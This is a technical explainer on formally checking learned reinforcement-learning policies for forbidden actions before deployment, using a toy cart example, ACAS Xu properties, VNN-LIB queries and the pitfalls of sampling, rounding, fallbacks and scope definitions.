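# Checking a learned policy for forbidden actions before deployment

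## Learned policies and the actions they must not take

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions. The software tries actions, receives a number grading the result of each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total over time. Researchers have applied this method to games, robots, traffic control and driving. Training produces a policy, the rule the software uses to pick its next action. In some situations, certain actions are unacceptable however well the policy does otherwise. For example, a robot should not drive forward when a wall is in front of it. If the policy no longer changes, engineers can check for such actions before deployment by working out what the policy would do in each situation that matters.

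### States, actions and scores

The decision-making software is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the present situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that grades the step. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, chooses the action π(s) in state s. Training looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the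 rewards of successive steps.

In this invented example, a small cart rolls along a track towards an obstacle. Its state is a pair (d, v), where the gap d is the number of free cells in front of it, from 0 to 3, and the speed v is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, which makes twelve states. The agent can brake (B), which lowers the speed by one, hold (H), which keeps it, or accelerate (A), which raises it by one. The speed always stays between 0 and 2, so accelerating at 2 leaves it unchanged. The cart then advances by the new speed, with no randomness. If that speed exceeds d, the cart collides; otherwise the gap shrinks by the distance covered. For example, accelerating at (3,0) gives speed 1 and takes the cart to (2,1).

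Many training methods score each action by its Q-value. Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A table can hold the scores for twelve states. For more states, engineers train a neural network that takes the state as input and computes one score per action. The policy takes the action with the highest score: π(s) = argmax Q(s, a) over all actions a. These networks can be small. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes one that steers a wheeled robot. It has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target), two layers of 16 units, and three outputs for forward, left and right. Other training methods produce networks that output action probabilities instead of expected rewards, but the policy can still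 take the action with the largest output.

The scores are estimates, and errors in them lead to bad choices. Suppose the cart loses 10 points if it collides, and the run ends. The true Q-value of accelerating at (1,2) is then −10, because the speed stays at 2 and the gap is only 1. A network trained on few examples of this state might still compute 0.6 for accelerate, 0.5 for brake and −3 for hold. The policy would then choose to accelerate because it has the highest score, and the cart would hit the obstacle.

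Taking the highest score in all twelve states gives the cart's policy:

| Gap | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | A | H | B |
| d = 2 | A | H | B |
| d = 1 | H | B | A |
| d = 0 | H | B | B |

The engineers' one requirement is that the cart never accelerates when d is at most 1. This applies to the six entries in the two bottom rows, where the only violation is the A at (1,2). The A's at (3,0) and (2,0) are allowed because the gap there is larger than 1. This check took no simulation or statistics, but we can't tell from the table of actions alone whether the cart ever reaches (1,2). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this kind of check step-wise, meaning that it covers single decisions but not where they lead.

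Requirements of this form name an action to avoid and leave the alternative open. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) wrote four of them for a simulated robotic endoscope in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*. When a bright region at one edge of the camera image shows that the colon wall is close on that side, the tip must not steer towards it. They deliberately did not prescribe where it should steer instead, because doing so might have ruled out good strategies that training could find.

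### What a good average leaves out

Developers usually judge a policy by its average reward over many runs. If one run in 10,000 starts the cart at (1,2), the 10-point penalty for the collision lowers the average by a thousandth of a point, which nobody will notice.

Counting failures works better than averaging rewards, but rare failures take many runs to find. If a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, and pushing this below 5% takes about 3/p runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) examined five agents controlling a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay on its feet. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fall, which is more runs than the entire training had taken. The paper also compared 50 versions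 of the agent saved at different points of training. In random testing 36 of them never fell, so the test gave no reason to prefer one of those 36 to another. By the same reasoning, checking that a car crashes no more than once in 100 million miles takes at least 100 million miles of test driving.

More recent agents show the same pattern. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran 100,000 random tests on each of four well-trained agents. The agent that balances a pole on a moving cart failed 226 times, a lunar lander 164, a car that has to climb out of a valley 56 and a walking humanoid 112. They had retrained the agents until each failed at least once but fewer than 500 times, so the figures don't show how often agents fail in general. But they illustrate how little such failures can lower the average reward. In the pole task, a run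 earns one point per step, up to 500. Even if all 226 failed runs had scored zero, the average would have been 498.87.

The problem also arises when the reward fully covers the safety requirement, as in the pole task, where the points stop when the pole falls. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) took policies with near-maximal reward on this task and computed, step by step, all the states each could reach from the permitted starting positions. None could be proved safe for the full 200 steps, and one could be proved safe for only 27. The calculation overestimates the set of reachable states, so a successful proof is reliable but a failed one can be a false alarm.

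The two robot studies are more informative about forbidden actions. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had reached their target in at least 96% of training runs. A verification program showed that 752 of them could choose "forward" with an obstacle close ahead and a free way to the side. Corsi and colleagues had policies that reached the end of every simulated colon, yet all 300 trained with a standard algorithm could steer upwards into a wall above the tip. They suspect, but have not shown, that images of a wall in that position were rare in training. They also trained policies under a limit on contact with the wall. Of 300 such policies, 221 still broke the same requirement, and three met all four requirements. The limit applied to the expected total contact over a run, so a policy could meet it and still make a bad choice in a particular state.

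These counts don't measure crash rates, because both checks covered every sensor reading within stated bounds, including readings that may never occur in use. Amir and colleagues did confirm on a physical robot that the faults were real. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) had already proposed reporting a violation rate, on the grounds that total reward is not informative enough to judge a model by.

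Smarter testing finds failures sooner. Lin and colleagues needed about 63 tests on average to find the first failure of the pole-balancing agent, against about 490 for random testing. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) distinguish falsification, which looks for a counterexample in which the system breaks its specification, from verification, which tries to prove that no counterexample exists. Reading all six relevant entries of the cart's table is verification on a very small scale.

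### Checking beforehand and blocking at run time

An offline check examines a finished policy before deployment. The alternative is a monitor, often called a shield, that inspects every action while the system runs, before the action takes effect. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes a common version, in which the system executes π(s) if it belongs to the set of safe actions for state s, and otherwise the shield replaces it with a safe action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more elaborate loop. A model of the environment predicts ten steps ahead, and a verifier then estimates the risk, replaces any action that would break a hard constraint, and passes uncertain cases to a human. The program logs both the proposed and the executed action.

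A monitor built on the cart's requirement would allow eleven of the twelve entries and replace A at (1,2), where the requirement permits both brake and hold. Braking reduces the speed to 1, so the cart rolls into the last free cell and can stop on the next step. Holding keeps the speed at 2, and the cart hits the obstacle as it would have without the monitor. At (0,2), no substitute prevents a collision, because even braking leaves the cart at speed 1 with no gap left. A shield meant to prevent collisions has to act before the cart reaches such a state, which requires working out in advance which states make a collision unavoidable.

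A monitor has to handle only the states that actually occur during operation. An offline check has to cover the whole range of states in question, and its result holds for one fixed policy, so engineers have to repeat it if they retrain. But the check uses no computing time during operation, and it exposes faults while engineers can still repair the policy or pick another candidate. Amir and colleagues add that choosing among finished policies leaves the chosen policy's decisions unchanged, whereas a shield alters them.

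For high-risk settings, König and colleagues accept only a formal proof about the deployed policy and regard every probabilistic guarantee as insufficient. This standard is demanding because a proof about whole runs, like theirs, needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, and outside a simulator such a model is itself open to doubt. A step-wise check doesn't need this model, but it guarantees less.

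Engineers can use both a check and a shield. The system in operation is then the policy together with its shield, so a check of the policy alone describes a different system.

### From a passed check to a safe cart

Suppose the engineers change the entry at (1,2) to brake and the table passes the check. They need five claims to conclude from this that the cart is safe.

1. The mapping is what runs. The deployed cart must take its actions from exactly this table. It does not if the software picks actions at random in proportion to their scores, or if somebody retrains the network after the check.
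2. The requirement expresses what its authors meant. Theirs also forbids accelerating at (1,0), where the cart would roll forward one cell and could still stop. They may have wanted that margin, or they may have overlooked the case, and no checking program can tell which.
3. The readout is faithful, meaning that the table agrees with the network in every state. If the table has B at (1,2) while the network still chooses A there, the table passes and the cart still accelerates.
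4. The check is sound: when it reports no violation, there is none. With six entries this comes down to not skipping one. With a network that takes continuous measurements as input, it depends on the mathematics and the code of the checking program.
5. Obeying the requirement prevents harm. For the cart this is false as it stands. At (0,2) the policy brakes, which the requirement allows, and the cart collides anyway. A policy that holds at (1,2) would also pass, and would also collide. The engineers need either a stronger requirement or a separate argument that the cart never gets into such states.

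## When a policy is a fixed mapping

Engineers can write a table like the cart's only if the policy is deterministic and memoryless. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action given the same present state and history. A memoryless policy bases its choice on the present state alone. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, combines the two properties by defining the policy as a function π from states to actions, where π(s) must be one of the actions available in s.

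A policy can be memoryless or deterministic without being both. If the cart tosses a coin to choose between hold and accelerate at (2,0), its policy is memoryless but not deterministic. If it holds at (2,1) after braking but brakes there after accelerating, its policy is deterministic but needs memory. Randomness in the environment doesn't affect whether a policy is deterministic. Even if the brakes sometimes failed on a slippery track, a policy that always chose to brake in a given state would still be deterministic there.

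### Taking the highest score

Suppose a network's outputs at (1,2) are −2 for accelerate, 0.5 for brake and −3 for hold. The softmax function turns outputs z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by dividing each e^zⱼ by the sum of these exponentials, giving about 7% for accelerate, 90% for brake and 3% for hold. Software that takes the most probable action always brakes, so the entry passes the check, but if the software instead draws an action at random with these probabilities, it accelerates towards the obstacle about once in 14 visits.

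Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used small video games to compare running a policy by taking its most probable action with running it by sampling. In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The trained policy never collided when it took the most probable action, but when it sampled, the probability of an eventual collision was 1. That probability has no time limit, so a small chance at each step can add up to certainty, and it doesn't measure how soon the collision comes. The results in two other games were the same either way, but checking a policy that takes the most probable action still provides no evidence about the same policy when it samples.

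Taking the highest score doesn't settle which action the cart takes in a tie. If brake and accelerate both score 0.5 at (1,2), either could be the argmax. Software commonly returns whichever comes first in its list of actions, so the cart accelerates if the list is A, B, H and brakes if it is B, A, H. Either order gives a fixed mapping, provided that the readout and the deployed cart use the same one, but breaking ties at random does not. A checker can avoid the question by counting every tie as a violation, as in an example from the survey by Marzari and colleagues. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the higher of the scores for left and right must be strictly greater than the score for forward.

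Rounding can create a tie or reverse a narrow lead. If brake scores 0.5004 and accelerate 0.5001, but the deployed software keeps only three decimals, both become 0.500 and the tie rule determines the action. The order of additions matters too. With four significant digits, adding 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1000, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1001. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network may choose one action on the engineers' workstation and another on the cart.

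Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They searched for and found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a verifier's claims about it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that respond to the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. They designed the networks to do this, so the result doesn't show how often differences in arithmetic change an ordinary policy's action.

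With twelve states, the engineers can compute every entry on the hardware and software that the cart will use. If the order of additions varies from run to run, as it can on parallel processors, they should also require the best permitted score to exceed the forbidden one by more than the largest possible rounding error.

### What the policy sees

A policy often receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings, instead of the state itself. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studies a policy that plans the maintenance of three bridges and writes O(s) for the observation in state s, so the action is π(O(s)). This is still a mapping from states to actions if each state always produces the same observation, but the policy must take the same action in states with identical observations.

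Suppose the cart's sensor gives the same reading for gaps of 1 and 2. At speed 0, the table lists hold for (1,0) and accelerate for (2,0), but the cart must now take the same action in both states. Accelerating breaks the requirement at (1,0), while holding obeys it but leaves the cart at (2,0) forever. Retraining can't solve this, because no memoryless policy can distinguish the two states with that sensor.

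With a noisy sensor, one state can produce several observations, so the policy is no longer a fixed mapping from states to actions. It is still a fixed mapping from observations to actions, which engineers can read out and check. But the result then applies to the measured gap, and they need a separate argument about how far that can be from the true gap. The bridge study sets this problem aside by treating the condition ratings its policy receives, from 0 to 9, as the true condition of the bridges, although Gross notes that trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component.

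Developers also change observations on purpose. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced *COOL-MC*, the verification tool that the bridge study uses. It lets users remap an input before it reaches the network. In one example, a taxi's network receives the value 6 for every fuel level from 6 to 10. This can change what the taxi does, so they verify the network together with the remapping.

### From the network's output to the action

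Software may also change the network's choice before carrying it out. Each year, the bridge policy picks one of four measures for each of three bridges: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4), which makes 64 possible combinations. The budget is 10 units per four-year cycle, and a combination is unavailable if it costs more than what remains. If the network chooses an unavailable combination, the simulator substitutes the first available one in lexicographic (dictionary) order of name. This is always a0_0_0, doing nothing on all three bridges, because it comes first in the order and costs nothing.

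Suppose that 3 units of budget remain in the middle of a cycle, bridge 1 is in serious condition, and the network's highest score is for replacing it. Replacement costs 4, so the simulator does nothing to any bridge, even though major maintenance was affordable. If the requirement is that a bridge in serious condition must never go without maintenance, an engineer who checks only the network's output finds no violation at bridge 1, but the network and simulator together do violate the requirement there.

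A mask instead removes unavailable actions before the software compares scores, so the policy takes the highest-scoring available combination. Masks and fallbacks both give fixed mappings, but the mappings can differ. Engineers can also mask forbidden actions as a repair.

Gross uses a similar fallback in the paper on weight-space programming, substituting the first available action in alphabetical order. The names of the actions therefore affect what the system does. Suppose the cart's software treated brake as unavailable at speed 0, and the network chose brake at (1,0). The fallback would select accelerate, which the requirement forbids. If the engineers had named that action "speed up", the cart would hold instead.

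Engineers need to read out the complete function from the state to the action the system carries out. This function includes the sensor, any preprocessing, the network, the tie rule, and any mask or fallback.

### Policies with memory

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy with a finite memory becomes a fixed mapping once the memory is part of the state. If the cart remembers whether its last action was to accelerate, the state gains one bit, m, and becomes (d, v, m). The table now has 24 entries, and the requirement covers twelve of them instead of six. Each further bit doubles the number of entries.

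Some of the new entries describe situations that can't occur. A cart that has just accelerated is moving, so it can't be at speed 0 with m = 1. If the table lists accelerate at (1,0) with m = 1, a check of all 24 entries reports a violation that can't happen.

Model builders often include the relevant history in the state from the start. The bridge model's state includes the year, the position in the budget cycle and the money left, so the policy can account for past spending without storing a record of it.

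A recurrent neural network's memory is a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Marzari and colleagues define the check for such policies in terms of the network f, the current observation o, the set Y of unsafe outputs, and the set H* of hidden states that some real history of interaction can produce. The policy violates the requirement exactly when f(h, o) ∈ Y for some h in H*.

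H* is hard to find because it depends on both the policy and the environment. Existing methods usually check a larger set that contains H* and is easier to describe. If no hidden state in the larger set leads to a forbidden action, the policy passes. If one does, it may be a hidden state that no real history produces, like the stationary cart that has just accelerated. Other methods approximate the network by a machine with finitely many memory states, but the number of memory states can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

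### Language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, take the history directly as input, and it grows with every step. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem. One reason is the varying input length, and another is that the calculations inside a transformer don't fit the methods that work for simpler networks.

A language-model agent is memoryless by definition if its state includes the whole interaction so far. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines the state this way and treats replies, code edits and calls to other programs as actions. But a table listing the action for every state would be too large to write out. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the history as a list that starts with the user's request and gains one output per round. Because the list only grows, no state repeats within a run.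 If each round can produce 100 different outputs, a single request leads to 10²⁰ possible lists after ten rounds.

A summary of the history can be much smaller. *Stateful CARS* (2026) uses one that can include the agent's permissions, its remaining budget and the relevant database facts. Such a summary determines which actions the rules allow, provided that it keeps everything the rules depend on. But the model still responds to the full text, so two histories with the same summary can lead to different actions.

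The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which checks treat the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, a component that might return any of its possible answers. A pass then holds whatever the model does, but it is a result about the program around the model. The check fails if that program lets through a single harmful answer.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) gave the language model only the current state, without the history. A function I turns the state into a prompt, the model f answers it, and a parser P extracts an action from the answer, so π(s) = P(f(I(s))). Language models normally pick words partly at random, so the researchers fixed the random seed to make the answers repeatable. If the parser finds no valid action, it can return a default.

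Five small open models were tested on three toy problems. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes. Four of the models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 96%, against 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because it visited only four squares and the shortest route covers seven. In a taxi problem, one model gave invalid answers in two of the six states it reached, so default actions made up a third of its mapping.

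Larger models would probably score better, but giving a model only the current state has drawbacks however capable the model is. The model can't use an earlier instruction, a search result or its own notes unless they are part of the state, and adding them multiplies the number of states to check. The prompt may also leave out parts of the state. The taxi prompt gave only the position and the fuel level, so the model's choice of action couldn't depend on where the passenger was. The check can also be slow. With a model that reasons at length before answering, it took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The result holds only for the combination of model, prompt, seed and parser that was checked.

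The weight-space method avoids most of these drawbacks by using the language model only before deployment, to write the weights of a small network that then chooses the actions. Gross reports that in all 18 runs, across three small problems, the network reached the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve. The policy is deterministic and memoryless, so engineers can check it like any other small network.

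### More than one possible action

A permissive controller gives a set C(s) of actions for each state and leaves the final choice to another component or a person. Let F be the set of forbidden actions. The weaker condition requires C(s) to contain at least one action outside F, and the stronger one requires C(s) ∩ F = ∅. If C(1,2) contains accelerate and brake, and only one of them is allowed, it meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. When any action in C(s) can be chosen, only the stronger condition rules out a forbidden action.

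Ashok and colleagues' software can reduce a permissive controller to one action per state. It keeps only actions from the original sets, so a controller that met the stronger condition still meets it afterwards. However, the reduced controller may be useless. In their cruise-control example, it only ever slowed the car to its minimum speed, which was safe but did not serve the secondary aim of staying close to the car in front. In a task with a goal to reach, the reduction might keep an action that leaves the system where it is.

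Sets of actions are also useful when a sensor is imprecise. Gross and colleagues collect every action the policy would choose at any of the fuel levels a sensor might confuse. If the cart's sensor sometimes reports a gap of 1 as 2, the set at (1,0) consists of hold and accelerate, so the cart fails the stronger condition there.

A policy that samples from softmax probabilities gives every action a nonzero chance. A requirement never to accelerate therefore fails in every state of the scope, unless a mask removes the action. Engineers instead have to limit the total probability of the forbidden actions to at most p in each state of the scope. The sampling cart, with its 7% chance of accelerating at (1,2), would meet a limit of 10% there but not one of 5%. Even at 1% per decision, the chance of at least one forbidden action in 100 independent decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

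Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such limits for whole regions of states. They work out the lowest and highest values each network output can take in a region, and turn these into lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action. If the bounds are too far apart, they split the region and repeat the calculation. They then use the bounds to limit the probability of a failure within a given number of steps. In a cruise-control task, their most precise calculation took about two and a half hours and showed that the chance of hitting the car in front within seven steps was at most 3.1%. A coarser calculation took half an hour and gave a limit of 62%, so a high limit may reflect a rough calculation rather than a dangerous policy.

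## Stating a forbidden-action requirement

The demand that the cart never accelerates when d is at most 1 names some states and an action to avoid in them. In general, a forbidden-action requirement consists of a scope X, the set of states it applies to, and a set F of forbidden actions. A policy π meets the requirement if

π(s) ∉ F for every s in X.

For the cart, X contains the six states with d ≤ 1, and F contains only A. The policy breaks the requirement if π(s) ∈ F for at least one s in X, as happens at (1,2).

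### Searching for a violation

Most checking programs search for a violation instead of trying to confirm the requirement directly. This answers the same question, because every state in X gets a permitted action exactly when no state in X gets a forbidden one. Searching for a violation also suits existing solvers, which take a list of conditions and look for values that satisfy all of them at once. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes the general method, in which the solver tries to prove that a condition P on the input implies a condition Q on the output by searching for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

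If the solver finds a state in which the policy takes a forbidden action, it returns "satisfiable" along with that state as a counterexample, which the engineers can confirm by running the policy on it. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the requirement holds, but the engineers can't confirm this by checking a single state, so they have to trust the solver. If the solver runs out of time, they still don't know whether the requirement holds.

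VNN-LIB is a common language for such queries. Suppose the cart's network takes the gap X[0] and the speed X[1], and computes the scores Y[0] for accelerate, Y[1] for brake and Y[2] for hold. In the notation defined by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the core of the query is:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 2.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
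(assert (>= Y[0] Y[2]))
```

The first four lines give the scope. The last two describe the violation, in which accelerate scores at least as high as brake and hold. The solver checks only whether some input makes every line true, so the query has to describe the forbidden behaviour. If the last two lines described permitted behaviour instead, the solver could return (0,0), where the cart holds, which would prove nothing about the other five states. The query also allows gaps such as 0.5, which the cart never has, so the engineers should check that a counterexample is a real state.

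The full query also declares a number type. If it is an ordinary type such as float32, the query is about the network's actual rounded arithmetic. If it is "real", the solver may ignore rounding, which can cause errors.

### Comparing scores

When the policy takes the highest score, it never chooses action a in X if in every state of X some other action scores strictly higher:

max over b ≠ a of y_b(s) > y_a(s) for every s in X,

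where y_b(s) is the score of action b in state s. The action that beats a may differ from state to state. At (1,0) hold can beat accelerate, and at (1,1) brake can. Requiring brake to beat accelerate everywhere would be stricter, and it would fail a cart that holds at (1,0) with scores of 0.8 for hold, 0.4 for accelerate and 0.1 for brake.

A violation is a state where y_a(s) ≥ y_b(s) for every other action b. At (1,2), where accelerate scores 0.6, brake 0.5 and hold −3, both inequalities are true. If F contains several actions, the engineers can run one query for each. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) notes that existing verifiers are best suited to properties of this kind, which constrain one known output relative to the others.

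Only the order of the scores matters. Suppose accelerate's score ranges from 0 to 3 over the scope and brake's from 1 to 4, but in every state brake's score is exactly 1 higher. The ranges overlap, yet the policy never accelerates. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* points out that even perfect bounds on each output can therefore leave such a requirement undecided. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) accordingly replaces an older kind of property, that an output lies in a fixed interval, with the property that an output is lower than the others.

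### Safe outputs or unsafe outputs

Amir and colleagues usually write the unwanted behaviour into the output condition, while Corsi and colleagues write the wanted behaviour and then search for its negation.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines Y as the set of unsafe outputs, so the policy fails if f(x) ∈ Y for some x in the scope. But its navigation example uses Y for the safe outputs, those with max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which is the earlier condition that turning left or right must outscore driving forward. If both are taken literally, the policy fails whenever the robot turns away from the obstacle.

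The survey's second definition is for methods that compute the set of all outputs the network can produce over X. Under this definition, there is a violation only if the whole set lies inside Y. The cart's policy uses all three actions within its scope, so with Y = {A} this test would miss the violation at (1,2). If Y held the safe outputs instead, checking that the whole set lies inside Y would be the right way to decide whether the policy passes.

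In what follows, F always lists forbidden actions and a query always describes a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the policy passes.

### Requirements for an aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, and the speed of its own aircraft, the ownship. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten requirements for an early prototype with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The prototype issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the inequalities above change direction.

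| Property | Situation | Demand | Forbidden advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and significantly slower | COC score at most 1500 | (raw score) |
| φ2 | Same as φ1 | COC score never the highest | (raw score) |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead, moving towards the ownship | COC score not the lowest | COC |
| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship | COC score not the lowest | COC |
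| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | The other four |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC | The other four |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Strong left, strong right |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left | The other three |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | The other four |
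| φ10 | Intruder far away | COC | The other four |

Demanding one action is the same as forbidding all the others, so the general formula also covers φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10. These requirements are much stricter than φ3, which lets the network choose any of four turns. Under φ5, even a weak right turn is a violation. The network violates φ3 only if COC scores no higher than each of the other four advisories, so the query contains four inequalities that must all hold. It violates φ5 if any one of the other four advisories scores no higher than strong right, so the engineers must either use an "or" in the query or run four separate queries.

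φ1 and φ2 are not forbidden-action requirements. Adding 2000 to every score would leave all the advisories unchanged but could break φ1. φ2 depends on which advisory comes last, while a table of final actions records only which comes first.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tried to check the ten properties on the lookup tables that the networks approximate. They converted the tables into compressed graphs that hold only the final advisory, but they still list verdicts for φ1 and φ2. These verdicts can't be about the two properties as Katz and colleagues wrote them, because those properties depend on the scores, which the graphs leave out.

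### Robustness and reachability

A policy is robust if it takes the same action throughout a neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The advisory doesn't have to be a good one. A cart that accelerated in every state would be robust but would break the requirement six times. A cart could also obey the requirement at (1,2) and (1,1) without being robust, by braking in the first state and holding in the second.

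Marzari and colleagues note that robustness and a forbidden-action requirement can coincide when the scope is a small region around one state. If the action at the centre is permitted, robustness throughout the region implies that the requirement holds there. The reverse is guaranteed only if exactly one action is permitted.

A policy violates a forbidden-action requirement if it chooses a forbidden action in even one state, so a single state is enough as a counterexample. A requirement such as "the cart never collides" concerns the states that the cart reaches, so its counterexample is a sequence of steps ending in a collision.

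Engineers can sometimes restate a requirement about states as one about actions. The robot that Amir and colleagues studied turns on the spot, so driving forward is the only action that can cause a collision on the next step. This let them express "no collision on the next step" as a ban on driving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead or slightly to one side. For collisions several steps away, engineers have to derive the forbidden actions from the dynamics.

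### Describing the scope

The simplest scope gives each input a lower and an upper limit. φ3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The ownship must be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The intruder's heading relative to the ownship's must be at least 3.10 radians (π radians would be exactly opposite).

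These limits cover less than the words "directly ahead and moving towards the ownship". An intruder 1,400 feet away is outside the scope. Angles run from −π to π, and both ends mean the same direction, so an intruder with a relative heading of −3.12 is flying almost straight at the ownship, but it is also outside the scope. A scope can avoid this kind of gap by joining two intervals, as φ6 does for the intruder's direction.

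The endoscope requirements have a gap too. Corsi and colleagues divide the camera image into 16 squares and give each a brightness from 0 to 1. Each of the four requirements applies only when the squares along one edge are between 0.8 and 1 and all the others are between 0 and 0.6. None of them covers an image with any square at 0.7, or one that is bright along two edges.

Other scopes depend on a relation between variables. In φ4 the intruder is slower than the ownship, but Katz and colleagues express this with separate intervals, at least 1,000 feet per second for the ownship and 700 to 800 for the intruder. These intervals exclude an ownship at 900 with an intruder at 750. Boniol and colleagues instead include the relation between the two speeds, v_int ≤ v_own, directly in a new property. It requires COC if a slower intruder approaches from behind, at a distance of 8,500 to 62,000 feet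 and on nearly the same heading. "Approaches" is misleading, since an aircraft behind that is no faster hardly closes the gap. Boniol and colleagues present such relations as an advantage of decision diagrams over the interval methods typical for networks. VNN-LIB can also express them, although some solvers may not handle them well.

For the cart, a relational version might forbid accelerating whenever v ≥ d. This also covers six states, but it includes (2,2) instead of (1,0), where the cart could accelerate and still stop. No single pair of intervals describes this set. Neither version forbids accelerating at (2,1), which would take the cart to (0,2), where a collision is unavoidable.

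A scope can also be a finite list of states, which is convenient for a lookup table. Each ACAS Xu table has nearly 90 million entries, and the system uses the entry nearest to the measured situation. For a situation just inside the scope, the system may therefore use an entry just outside it. To cover the whole scope, the list must include every entry the system can use for situations in the scope.

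### Empty scopes, conflicts and exceptions

Every policy meets a requirement with an empty scope, because there is no state in which to break it. Suppose the engineers want to cover the cart's top speed of 2 but write v > 2 instead of v ≥ 2. No state has v > 2, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", as it would for a real pass. Scaling an input can also leave the scope empty. If the network receives d/3 instead of d, this input never exceeds 1, so a scope that requires it to be at least 2 contains no states.

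Narrow intervals are risky when the check runs on a table, because they may contain none of the table's values. The ACAS Xu tables have 39 values for the intruder's heading, on average about 0.17 radians apart over the full circle. The heading interval in φ5 is 0.005 radians wide, so it could easily have fallen between two of them.

To check that the scope isn't empty, engineers can remove the output conditions from the query and run it again. It should then return a state. This check doesn't detect a query that forbids the wrong action. VNN-LIB identifies a score by its position, so if a retrained network lists brake first, the old query forbids braking instead of accelerating. Engineers could find this mistake by running the query on a policy known to accelerate within the scope and on one known never to do so.

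Requirements can also conflict. Suppose the engineers add two rules for a cart at speed 0: never brake, because it has no effect, and never hold, because the cart should get moving. Together with the original requirement, these rules forbid all three actions at (0,0) and (1,0), so every policy fails. Engineers can find such conflicts without the policy by listing the actions that the requirements forbid in each state and checking that at least one available action remains. In the bridge example, doing nothing is the only available action once the budget is spent, so no policy can then obey a rule that a bridge in serious condition must never go without maintenance.

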